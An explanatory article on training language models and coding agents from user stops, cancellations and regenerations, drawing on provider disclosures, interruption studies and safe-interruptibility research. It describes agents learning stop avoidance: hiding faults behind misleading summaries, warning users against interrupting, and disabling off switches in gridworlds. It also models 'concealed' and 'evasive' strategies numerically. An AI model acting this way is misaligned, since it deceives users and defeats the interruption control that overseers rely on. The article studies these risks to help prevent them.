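# User stops, cancellations and regenerations as reward signals for deployed language models

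## How stops, cancellations and regenerations become training data

Users of a chatbot or an AI agent can usually stop an answer while it is still appearing, cancel a task partway through, or ask for another answer to the same question. The product can log each of these actions, and its developer can use the log to train the next version of the model.

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent, a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands, to fix a bug in the login page of an online shop. The agent reads two relevant files, then starts rewriting the payment code. The programmer sees the wrong files changing and presses stop. The log now contains the request, every step the agent took up to that moment, and the click, but not the programmer's reason. Perhaps the payment code had nothing to do with the bug, or perhaps it did, but a colleague was working on those files. The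 log also doesn't show whether the change would have worked if the agent had finished it.

### What the log holds

A stop is any user action that ends a model's output or an agent's run before the model would have ended it, including cancelling an agent's task. A regeneration, or retry, is a request for a new answer to the same prompt. Abandonment is when the user leaves without replying. All three are implicit feedback, which is behaviour that a product logs during ordinary use and that a developer reads as a judgement. A thumbs-up is explicit feedback because the product asked for a rating.

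A coding agent's log can be very detailed. *Wink* (2026), which presents a system for correcting coding agents mid-run, describes a trajectory containing the user's messages, the agent's messages and reasoning, its tool calls, and their results. The agent normally ends by producing a diff, a record of the lines it changed. A stopped run may have hundreds of steps but no final diff, which leaves only half-finished code to test.

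Cloudscape Design System's *Response regeneration* (2025), a guide for interface designers from Amazon Web Services, describes a regenerate button that resubmits exactly the same input, whether the earlier answer was complete or the user had stopped it. Typing "try again" instead sends a new message, which the model interprets in context. Regenerating also removes every message after the regenerated answer from the conversation, so a developer who wants to compare the old answer with the new one must have saved the old one elsewhere.

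Abandonment is harder to interpret than either click, because a person who leaves may be frustrated or may have got what they needed.

### Policies, rewards and preference pairs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. An agent's actions, such as opening a file, come from the same process. In this sense the model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts.

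Reinforcement learning does so by means of a reward, a number that training tries to make larger on average. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) the company describes its own version. It gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them, and updates the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. A common method for the update is the policy gradient, which in its simplest form changes the weights after each run as follows:

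change in weights = step size × (reward − baseline) × gradient of log π(run)

Here π(run) is the probability the policy gave to the actions in the run, and the gradient is the direction to move the weights to make that run more likely. The baseline is typically the average reward of comparable runs. The update makes runs with rewards above the baseline more likely and those below it less likely.

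Suppose the agent has only two options: edit the payment code, with probability 40%, or ask the programmer a question, with probability 60%. It edits, the programmer stops it, and the developer assigns a reward of −1 with a baseline of zero. One update with a step size of 0.5, applied directly to the scores behind the two probabilities, cuts the chance of editing to about 27%. The lost 13 percentage points go to asking a question, the only other option. In a real model, they would spread over everything else the agent might have done, good or bad, because the penalty doesn't specify what the agent should have done instead.

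The formula assumes on-policy data, meaning runs by the same version of the model being trained. Last month's logs come from an earlier version, so a developer who uses them has to correct for the difference or accept some error.

People cannot rate every response that a model writes in training, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict a judgement or a user reaction. They use its score as the reward or as a filter. Reward models usually learn from preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In the standard formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted probability is 73%, and if it scores two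 points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make these predictions fit the recorded choices. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and use the pairs to adjust the language model directly.

### From the log to the next model

The most direct way to use a stop is to give the stopped run a negative reward and update the policy on it. Because the whole run gets a single reward, the programmer's click lowers the probability of everything the agent did in it, the two sensible file reads as well as the payment edit. Enough data partly corrects this, since sensible reads also appear in many runs that nobody stops. But more data does not help when people stop agents for reasons unrelated to mistakes, as they often do.

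A developer can instead label each answer or run "stopped" or "not stopped" and train a reward model to predict the label. That model can then score runs that no user watched. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used a similar method with abandonment. Their data contained 3.1 million messages by BlenderBot, an earlier chatbot from Meta. They labelled a message 1 if the user replied and 0 if the user quit, and trained a classifier on the labels. BlenderBot then generated 20 candidate answers at each turn and sent the one the classifier scored highest.

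Such labels are hard to interpret when the user did not click. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a click on "copy" as a sign that the user both liked the answer and acted on it, so a missing click could mean that either was absent. A stop suggests dissatisfaction rather than approval, but its absence is also ambiguous. The user may have been satisfied with the run, or may have been in another window.

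Regenerations can be turned into preference pairs, with the first answer as the rejected one and its replacement as the chosen one. *UPSHIFT* (2026) gives some support for this, since it starts from the premise that users' interventions are, on average, attempts to get a more satisfying next response. It allows for exceptions where the model misunderstands, the follow-up simply moves the task along, or the user's goals change. But the paper is about follow-up messages, which contain information about what the user wants. A bare click on "regenerate" adds no such information, and the model draws the second answer from the same probabilities as the first. The replacement is better on average only to the extent that people click when the first answer was worse than usual for that prompt. If they click out of curiosity (and Cloudscape Design System presents the button partly as a way to explore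 alternatives), either answer is equally likely to be the better one.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes even typed feedback as "noisy as a learning signal" in its subtitle. The study used a reward model to score new answers against the original request alone and against the request plus the user's follow-up, on the grounds that two messages specify the user's intent more fully than one. The second kind of scoring isn't possible when a user regenerates an answer without typing anything, because there is no follow-up.

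When a pair begins with a stop, the rejected answer is a fragment and the chosen one is usually complete. A reward model could therefore get most such pairs right by favouring answers that end properly, while learning almost nothing about why the user stopped the first answer. Cutting both answers to the same length would remove this shortcut.

The remaining method is to keep only the sessions that nobody interrupted and train the model to imitate them. According to *SWE-Trail* (2026), developers of coding agents commonly use a similar filter, sampling several runs for each software issue and keeping those that pass tests or satisfy a judge. The absence of a stop is a much weaker check than a passed test. Besides good runs, the filter keeps easy tasks, runs that nobody watched, and runs whose faults nobody noticed. It also discards sessions in which the user stopped the agent, redirected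 it and got an excellent result. Although this method penalises no run, it still shifts the model towards the kinds of runs that people tend to let finish.

### What a falling stop rate can mean

All four routes push the model towards being stopped less often. A user stops a run only if there is a reason to, they notice it, and they are able and willing to act. Training can lower the stop rate by changing any of these conditions, and each case is logged as a run without a stop. The agent may do better work and leave the payment code alone. It may do the same bad work but make it harder to see, for instance by rewriting the payment code and summarizing the change as a login fix. Or it may make the user less able or less willing to stop it, for instance by making the risky edit before its explanation appears, or by warning that an interruption now could corrupt the project.

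Stop avoidance is behaviour that makes a stop less likely without removing a fault that would justify one. It is a kind of reward hacking, or earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. It can arise without the model planning to deceive anyone, because training raises the probability of whatever the model did in runs that people allowed to finish. The central question about these logs is how much of a fall in the stop rate comes from better work and how much from stop avoidance.

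The BlenderBot experiment is an early sign that the worry is justified. Pang and colleagues found that choosing answers by the predicted chance of a reply raised the share of controversial messages from 17% to 24.5%, and of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. Crowdworkers did not prefer these answers to the ordinary ones. The researchers suggest that the chatbot may have kept people talking by provoking them. When they selected instead for a joyful reply of at least five words, controversial messages fell to 8.5% and crowdworkers preferred the new answers by 9.5 percentage points. BlenderBot was small by today's standards, and leaving a conversation differs from stopping an agent, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the choice of signal changed the chatbot's behavior even though the researchers only reranked finished answers and did no reinforcement learning.

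The stakes are higher with agents because the stop button is also a safety control. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) asks users to supervise Gemini's web browsing and tasks closely and to "interrupt if needed". Cloudscape Design System advises designers not to add any friction to stopping. A model that had learned to avoid stops could undo some of that protection even if the button itself worked perfectly.

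### What providers disclose

Major providers are fairly open about whether they train on people's conversations. However, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and GitHub do not say whether they use stops or regenerations as rewards in the policies and training disclosures described below.

OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, and excludes business customers' data by default, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), which does not mention stops or regenerations. The company has been more specific about ratings. In a 2025 account of a sycophantic GPT‑4o update, OpenAI disclosed that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Its early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together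 weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Usage patterns also appear in that account, but only as a metric in A/B tests, in which a small share of users try a candidate model before launch. Such a metric has less influence than a reward, but its influence is not negligible. OpenAI launched the update because of good test results, despite doubts from some of its expert testers.

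Since Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), users of the Free, Pro and Max plans have been able to choose whether the company may train on their chats and coding sessions. If they agree, it may keep the data for five years. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that the permission covers the entire conversation and that the company may also train on thumbs ratings. A coding session might well include the point at which the user interrupted, but Anthropic does not discuss interruptions or retries in that document.

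In *Data usage*, Anthropic rules out training on answers to the satisfaction survey that appears during sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. It separately logs "usage patterns" as an operational metric but does not describe using them as reward. The training data summary for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists public web data, public and private datasets and synthetic data, and does not mention user chats.

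Google's wording is the broadest. Google lists interaction logs and the steps its models take to complete a task among the data it collects, and it includes "product usage" in the saved activity that it may use to train generative models. A click on stop could count as part of the interaction logs or as product usage. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists "user interactions with the model" as training data and also mentions reinforcement-learning data and human-preference data, but does not explain whether the user interactions feed into either of these.

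On 24 April 2026, GitHub began training on interaction data from individual users of its Copilot coding assistant who have not opted out. The data it lists include outputs that users accepted or modified, navigation patterns, thumbs ratings, and interactions with features such as chat. Accepting a suggestion is implicit feedback, so GitHub comes closer than the others to naming stops and regenerations as training data, but it mentions neither. It also does not say whether the data serve as reward, as a filter or as text to imitate.

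The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The template requires them to disclose whether they trained on user interactions, along with the type of data and the services it came from (European Commission, *General FAQ*). They do not have to explain how training uses those interactions. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists user chats with Gemini Apps as a source but does not describe their use in training.

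Compliance is also patchy. AIAL, a research lab at Trinity College Dublin, reports in *GPAI Training Transparency* that it found 80 such summaries, and none for another 46 models that it thinks need one. It gave OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has disclosed much more than the law requires, including how it trains its models on live user reactions.

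## Why people interrupt coding agents

Whether a stop should lower an agent's reward depends on why the user stopped it. Two large studies from 2026 examined interruptions of coding agents. Anthropic sorted them by apparent reason, and researchers at Stanford University compared them with the complaints users type after the agent finishes. Both studies count turns, where a turn is everything the agent does between one user message and the next.

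### The reasons for an interruption

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 500,000 interruptions from interactive Claude Code sessions and had Claude infer the reason for each from the surrounding conversation. It then grouped similar reasons, merged some groups by hand and reported the common ones. The last column below is an interpretation and not part of Anthropic's results.

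| Reason for the interruption | Share | Was the model at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Sometimes |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | Sometimes |
| The user had received enough help to go on alone | 7% | No |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% | No |
| To change the requirements | 5% | No |
| No published reason | 32% | Unknown |

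The five published shares add up to 68%. Anthropic notes that its list is not exhaustive, so the reasons for nearly a third of the interruptions remain unknown.

In 19% of the interruptions, users had enough help, wanted to take over or changed their requirements. These are false positives, because the model's mistakes didn't cause them. Penalizing every stop would therefore be wrong about one time in five, even if mistakes caused all the others. The true share is probably higher, because the two largest categories mix the model's faults with other causes.

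"Missing technical context" is the clearest case. A programmer who stops the agent to explain that a colleague is working on the payment files is supplying something the agent may have had no way to know. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how common such gaps are. It analyses 16,118 episodes from real coding sessions in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. The agent had misread what the developer wanted in 27% of the episodes, and in 44% of those the developer's request had a consequential gap. One agent, for example, took "pagination" to mean infinite scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages. The agent could have asked, but an agent can also ask questions to avoid a penalty, a problem discussed later with Cursor's live training.

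The same study shows that many corrections are deserved. The agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38% of the episodes, and the researchers attributed about three quarters of these to a failure to follow instructions. Deciding who was at fault is hard even for people reading without time pressure. When two researchers independently labelled the causes of 100 episodes, they agreed on 65% of them.

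Slowness is also ambiguous, because the model may have taken needless steps or the servers may have been busy. Anthropic says that the same model can run at very different speeds, and that a fast mode for its Opus 4.6 produces output 2.5 times faster than the regular mode. Penalizing slow runs in training would not speed up the servers, but it could teach the model to take fewer steps, including fewer checks of its own work.

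All of these percentages come from Claude's classifications of the sessions. Anthropic's researchers could not inspect the underlying data for privacy reasons, though they compared the classifications with internal data where they could. Tang and colleagues used a similar setup and found that it needed a second check, which threw out 46% of the 29,896 episodes that GPT-5.4 had first proposed. In a sample they read themselves, the model had sometimes flagged behaviour that the developer never complained about, or had blamed the agent on the basis of files missing from the log. Anthropic's task was easier in one respect, because every interruption in its sample really happened. But users often don't explain why they interrupt, so the classifier has to guess. The figures show that reasons vary widely, but they are too rough to use for setting the size of a penalty.

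This variety may arise partly because users have few other ways to step in. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports interviews with 12 experienced users of coding agents, who found the existing ways of correcting an agent too coarse. A user who only wants the agent to leave one file alone may have to stop the whole task.

### Who is watching

The interruption rate also rises with the user's experience. Anthropic found that people with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users were also more likely to let Claude Code run without approving its individual actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions.

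Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The same bad edit could therefore appear in the log as a refused approval from one user and a stop from another. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some of the change may come from people adjusting their settings, since Claude Code asks for approval by default.

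Suppose the agent's work is equally good for newcomers and experienced users, but newcomers stop it in 5% of turns and experienced users in 9%. If each stop gives a reward of −1, the average reward per turn is −0.05 with newcomers and −0.09 with experienced users. Now suppose a developer tests two identical copies of a model, and newcomers account for 80% of the first copy's turns but only 20% of the second's. Users will stop the first copy in 5.8% of turns and the second in 8.2%, so the second will look about 40% worse only because more of its turns are with experienced users.

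Assigning users to the copies at random would fix that comparison but not training. If some people interrupt more often regardless of what the agent does, their extra penalties largely cancel out over many runs and mainly make learning noisier. But the penalty for a mistake depends on whether the user notices it. If experienced users stop 60% of the runs with a certain mistake and newcomers stop 20%, the average penalty for it is three times as large among experienced users. The model then learns mostly from the projects of people who watch closely. It might also learn to take more care when a request sounds as though an expert wrote it, although Anthropic did not test for this.

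Training a model to imitate only uninterrupted sessions creates a similar bias. If interruptions occurred independently across turns, about 60% of newcomers' ten-turn sessions would be kept, compared with 39% of experienced users'. The next model would learn disproportionately from sessions with the users who have the least practice supervising agents.

A falling rate of intervention can still be informative. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. Claude judged success, so the check is not fully independent, but the higher success rate makes it more likely that the drop in interventions reflects better work.

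### Objections that come after the turn

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from more than 700 public repositories. Version 2 of the dataset runs to September 2026. The developers all chose to install a tool from Entire.io that records agent sessions and links them to commits (saved sets of code changes). About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. The developers are early adopters working on public code, so programmers inside large companies may behave differently.

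In this dataset, users of Claude Code interrupted 4.5% of turns. They pushed back after another 45.7%, meaning that their next message corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. The pushback figure excludes interrupted turns, so in total 50.2% of turns drew a recorded objection. Interruptions make up about 9% of those turns.

A developer who looked only at stops would therefore miss about 91% of the turns users objected to. The label "not stopped", which applies to 95.5% of all turns, is weak because users pushed back after nearly half of those turns (45.7% of all turns). Many of these are false negatives, in which the agent was at fault but nobody stopped it.

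Pushback is also a rough measure of fault. The "correction" category includes users who change their minds, for instance by deciding to skip the tests. A small language model assigned the labels, and in a test on 100 messages it matched human judgement about whether a message was pushback 79% of the time. But the gap between 4.5% and 45.7% is too large for errors of this size to change the basic finding that users mostly let the agent finish and complain afterwards.

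Some interruptions are close to ordinary replies. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last recorded action was to present a finished plan, a step that makes up only 0.1% of its actions overall. According to Baumann and colleagues, these users were redirecting the agent before it had changed any code. This is a good time to step in because nothing needs undoing. Penalizing every stop would discourage the agent from presenting plans.

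When users deal with a problem themselves, the chat log may contain no objection. Users in SWE-chat deleted about 30% of agent-written lines before committing their work. The researchers checked 100 of these deletions, and in 92 cases the code did not reappear in the commit in any form. Some of the deleted code may have been harmless experimentation, but a reward based on stops would treat all of it as acceptable unless the user had also interrupted the agent. Tang and colleagues left silent rejections and direct edits out of their study because chat logs do not show them.

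Users also miss faults. Baumann and colleagues scanned every commit with Semgrep, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns. In sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, commits introduced 0.47 such patterns per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 where the user and the agent shared the writing. Yet interruption rates stayed between 3.5% and 5.2% across all the ways of working the researchers compared. A third of the findings came from a single rule about automated build steps, so the count doesn't measure how serious the problems were. Still, one kind of defect can be three times as common with little change in how often people interrupt the agent.

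The interruption rate also stayed roughly level from January to September, while the share of agent-written code that survived into commits rose from 44% to 59% between the April and September releases of SWE-chat. If the agents did improve, users still interrupted them about as often as before. But the number of repositories more than tripled between the releases, so the rise in surviving code may partly reflect different projects.

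### Work cut short

The reason for a stop can be unclear even when the agent's fault seems obvious. In one SWE-chat session, a user asked the agent to update a README, the file that introduces a software project. The agent began running installation commands instead of editing the file. The user interrupted and resent the request word for word.

The repeated request is useful evidence, and later methods train on this kind of message. It rules out a change of requirements and suggests that the user thought the first version was clear. It doesn't show what the agent would have done next. The agent may have misunderstood the task, or it may have been testing the installation steps before describing them in the README, and a reward of −1 doesn't distinguish between the two. Testing the steps would have been a reasonable aim, although the agent should probably have said so before installing anything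 on the user's computer.

A stopped run is hard to judge because there is no finished result to test. Baumann and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate each session's success from 0 to 100. When they read the 50 lowest-scoring sessions, they found that one of the most common failures was an interruption that ended the session before the agent could deliver anything useful. The rating instructions also told Claude to count an abrupt stop against the session. The researchers suggest that such ratings could help train reward models, but a reward model trained on them would also learn to score stopped work as poor.

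Some sessions never reach the dataset. Entire's tool publishes a session only along with a commit, so if the user throws away everything the agent did, there is no public record. The average success rating of the recorded sessions is 73.2. Baumann and colleagues calculated how far it would fall if some share of all sessions had been abandoned and deserved a score of zero:

true average = 73.2 × (1 − share abandoned)

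If abandoned sessions scored zero, the average would be 65.9 with 10% of sessions abandoned, 58.6 with 20%, and 51.2 with 30%. Nobody knows the real share, and zero may be too low for a session in which the user learned that an approach would not work. A provider's own logs could include these sessions, though usually not the user's reason for leaving.

### Simulated users that wait their turn

Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by using a language model to simulate the user. They can make every simulated user equally attentive and know why each one objects. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers use such simulators to train agents as well as to test them. But several of the simulators built for coding agents in 2026 speak only after the agent has finished a turn, so an agent would never be interrupted while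 training with them.

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turned 109 recorded coding sessions into tasks that new agents can attempt. After each completed turn, a simulator receives a summary of what the agent did and either sends a message or, by default, stays silent. The paper lists the simulator's inability to interrupt during a turn as a limitation.

The supervisor's objections after each turn tracked the quality of the agents. Wu and colleagues counted the corrections that each of seven models needed, with a mild nudge counting as a fifth of a correction. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 1.38 corrections per task, and the weakest, MiniMax-2.7, averaged 2.17. The correlation between corrections and success rate was −0.92. Seven models are a small sample, but the result makes sense because every agent had the same supervisor, so differences in the number of objections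 came mostly from the agents.

In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) tried to model the reasons behind the user's messages. Their system extracts from a recorded session what the user wanted, the criteria for satisfying each wish and the circumstances in which the user raised it. When the session is replayed with a new agent, a user simulator checks the agent's latest turn against these criteria, updates its record of what is still missing and writes one reply.

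This method can preserve a user's request but lose its timing. In one recording, the user rejected an edit just as the agent was starting on the code, and told it to create a branch (a separate line of development that leaves the main version untouched) before making any edits. The system turned this into a general request for a branch, which the simulated user could mention at any point. In the replay that Kim and colleagues print, the new agent wrote its patch, revised it and offered to review it before the simulated user mentioned a branch.

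To test their simulator, SWE-WhatIf, Kim and colleagues replayed 89 sessions with two versions of an agent. They told the first to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and the second to avoid them. With a good simulator, the second version should do better, judged by both the goals it met and the number of user messages it needed. It won 66% of comparisons using SWE-WhatIf, but only 56% using SWE-Together's simulator, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. In 96% of its replays, SWE-Together's simulator failed at least once to step in where the real user had, compared with about 6% for SWE-WhatIf.

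SWE-WhatIf assumes that the real user accepted every outcome they did not object to, so the simulated user treats any problem the real user left unmentioned as acceptable. Kim and colleagues also point out that their simulator reads every action the agent takes, while a real person may only skim them.

Other simulators for coding agents differ mainly in who decides when the user speaks. The simulated user in *SWE-DIVE* (2026) receives the agent's response and code changes after each turn, then writes the next prompt. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), the simulated user can inspect the agent's files, but only when the agent sends a message. *RealCLI* (2026) lets the user reply mid-turn if the agent asks a question. In the last two systems, a silent agent can work for a long time without the user being able to respond, whereas a real user with a stop button could interrupt it.

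Simulators for other kinds of agent do interrupt. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests agents that navigate websites, and sends them a new message after a preset proportion of the task, whatever they are doing. This measures how well an agent adapts to an interruption but not whether its behaviour provoked one. In *IHBench* (2026), which tests voice agents, a planner first decides that the user will interrupt, and the simulator then writes the interruption and cuts the agent's sentence short. *τ-Voice* (2026), also for voice agents, comes closest to deciding in real time. While the agent is speaking, a language model judges whether the user should cut in, based partly on whether the user has already heard enough. A coding simulator could run a similar check on each file edit, but calling a model that often would be expensive.

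An agent trained only with simulated users who wait for the end of a turn is never stopped, so it can't learn from them to avoid stops, but it also gets no practice with people who interrupt. Its developer can't use them to measure stop avoidance before release either. Adding interruptions would help only if the simulated users objected to the right things, and current checks on this are weak. Zhou and colleagues introduced ten defects into simulated users, such as ignoring a constraint or approving broken work. Three existing sets of tests each detected five or six of the ten, and their combined scores were higher for simulated users told to accept broken work than for unaltered ones.

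## How a penalty for being stopped changes what an agent learns

An agent can learn to avoid stops even when its developer attaches no penalty to them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) explains why with the example of a warehouse robot. The robot earns a reward of 0.6 for staying inside and sorting boxes, or 1 for going outside and carrying a box in, because carrying is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and brings it indoors, so the trip earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside and sort.

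The operator only wanted to keep the robot dry and still wants the boxes carried in. The robot changes its behaviour because each time it is shut down, it loses the reward it would have earned by continuing. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests is in the same position, because it misses that reward if a user stops it before it reaches the tests.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions during training do not teach it to seek or avoid them. However often people interrupt it, it should learn to act as though they never will again. In their formal version, pressing a button makes the agent follow a substitute policy, such as "stand still", with probability θ. The agent is safely interruptible if its learned policy eventually earns as much as the best uninterrupted policy would, even as θ rises towards 1. θ has to start below 1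 because an agent that people always interrupt in some situation never finds out what else it could do there.

Whether an agent meets this standard depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two classic algorithms, both keep a table Q of how much future reward to expect from each action in each situation. After every step, they move the entry for the latest action towards a target:

Q-learning target = r + γ × (highest Q of any action in the next situation)

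Sarsa target = r + γ × (Q of the action the agent actually takes next)

Here r is the reward for the step, and γ is a discount factor just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot has gone outside, it starts to rain, and the operator forces the action "shut down". Q-learning estimates the trip's value from the best action available outside, which is carrying a box, so its estimate stays near 1. Sarsa uses the action that actually followed, which half the time is a shutdown worth nothing, so its estimate settles near 0.5, below the 0.6 for sorting.

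Sarsa is an on-policy method, so it learns the value of the behaviour that actually occurs, including interruptions, whereas Q-learning is off-policy and can learn the best behaviour while following another. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, and that Sarsa is not. They also found that Sarsa can be fixed simply by computing the target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action the operator forced on it.

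### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) turned the problem into a test for agents that use neural networks. The agent walks across a small grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point for every step. Its route passes through a square that interrupts it half the time and holds it there until the episode ends. The agent can disable the interruption by taking a longer route over a button. Pressing the button gives a higher score on average, but a safely interruptible agent would ignore it.

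The researchers trained two agents. A2C, an on-policy method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of Q-learning, did not. Rainbow's result depended on the researchers changing their code so that it learned from the action the interruption forced on it rather than the action it had proposed.

Q-learning agents can also learn to prevent interruptions. In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) used a similar grid, where a simulated human pressed a button that moved a Q-learning agent away from the square where it earned 10 points a step. The agent lost a point for each step it took to walk back. It learned to go to the button first, disable it and then start work, which earned 9,945 points out of a possible 9,967. Another agent, never interrupted during training, left the button alone when the interruptions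 began and earned only 5,655. Orseau and Armstrong's proof covers interruptions that replace the agent's own action. Here the agent probably learned to disable the button because the algorithm treated the forced move as part of how the environment works, and so counted the points lost as a result.

### What the training objective counts

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied the general case, in which the action that takes place may differ from the one the policy chose. They concluded that the split between on-policy and off-policy methods does not predict which agents avoid interruptions. What matters is the objective that the algorithm works towards. They tested four algorithms on the off-switch grid:

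| Algorithm | On-policy? | Disables the off switch? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | No |
| Sarsa, using the policy's own next action | Yes | No |
| Sarsa, using the action that really followed | Yes | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |

Evolution strategies test variations of a policy and favour those with the highest total reward, regardless of why they did well. They therefore favour variations that avoid interruptions if that increases their total reward.

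Reinforcement learning for language models resembles evolution strategies in this respect. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO, a popular method, as sampling several answers to each problem and scoring each one relative to the others. GRPO has no separate model of how valuable each situation is, so the substitution that protects Q-learning can't be made. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can easily be made safely interruptible.

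Langlois and Everitt also distinguish two ways an agent can avoid an intervention. It can seek situations where intervention is less likely, for example by hiding from its supervisor or disabling the switch in advance. It can also change its current behaviour so that the supervisor sees no reason to step in, including by making that behaviour look more acceptable than it is.

Their second experiment shows both. An agent can do a task in a simulation or in reality, and in either it can complete the task as intended or exploit a flaw in the reward for an extra point. If it chooses reality, a supervisor first tests what its policy would do in the simulation, and aborts the run if the policy exploits the flaw there. Q-learning chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor caught it every time. The version of Sarsa that avoids interruptions chose the simulation, where the supervisor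 doesn't test the policy. Evolution strategies completed the task as intended in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, which earned the most reward. Each pattern appeared in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt say the low-scoring agents are arguably preferable, because their failures show the supervisor that the reward is faulty.

But ignoring interventions has a drawback. In another of their grids, a bottle of whisky gives a small reward but makes the agent's later moves mostly random. The two algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky because they ignored its effect on their later moves, while the other two avoided it.

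### Four ways of working under a stop penalty

An illustrative example shows what this could mean for a coding agent. Its numbers are made up and do not describe any real product. A run that the user lets finish earns 1. A stopped run earns nothing and also costs a penalty c. If s is the probability of a stop and k is the cost of any extra effort, then

expected return = (1 − s) − cs − k

The agent can work in four ways. In careful work, it makes extra checks, which reduce errors but lower its reward by 0.10. In careless work, it skips the checks. In concealed work, it is just as careless but hides the faults. In evasive work, it discourages the user from stopping it at all.

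| Way of working | s | k | Error rate | Return at c = 0 | Return at c = 1 | Return at c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Careless | 0.25 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Concealed | 0.08 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Evasive | 0.01 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

If being stopped carries no penalty beyond the forfeited reward, careful work earns more than careless work but less than hiding faults, as in the warehouse robot example. The formula does not include the error rate, so errors affect the agent's reward only when they lead to a stop.

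Raising the penalty c above 0.07 / 0.03, or about 2.33, makes careful work score higher than concealed work, because careful work is stopped slightly less often. But evasive work scores highest at every penalty, and its lead over careful work, 0.14 + 0.04c, grows as c rises. Developers who penalise a robot for human takeovers face the same choice of c.

Users also stop agents that are working well, which makes this problem worse. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, at least 19% of interruptions had nothing to do with the model's mistakes. Better work does little to prevent such stops, but evasion can prevent them. As an agent makes fewer mistakes, these stops account for more of the remaining penalty, so more of the reward that training can still gain comes from avoiding them.

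An agent can learn to avoid being stopped without tampering with the stop button. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives a thought experiment with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The driver in front often takes control to brake, which slows both cars, but he does not dare to brake when the second car is close behind. The second car therefore learns to follow too closely, and the first driver, who still has full control of his brake, stops using it even when there is snow on the road.

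### Why discarding stopped runs is not neutral

A developer could instead use no penalties and train the next model to imitate only uninterrupted sessions. Suppose the agent works in each of the four ways equally often. Removing the interrupted sessions leaves 95% of the careful sessions, 75% of the careless ones, 92% of the concealed ones and 99% of the evasive ones. The remaining data are about 26.3% careful, 20.8% careless, 25.5% concealed and 27.4% evasive.

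One round changes little, but the effect builds up if every new model reproduces its training data and its sessions pass through the same filter. After ten rounds, 45% of the work is evasive, 30% careful, 22% concealed and 3% careless. The stop rate has fallen from 9.8% to 4.4%, so someone who saw only that figure would think the agent had become twice as good, but the error rate has only fallen from 23.8% to 22.5%.

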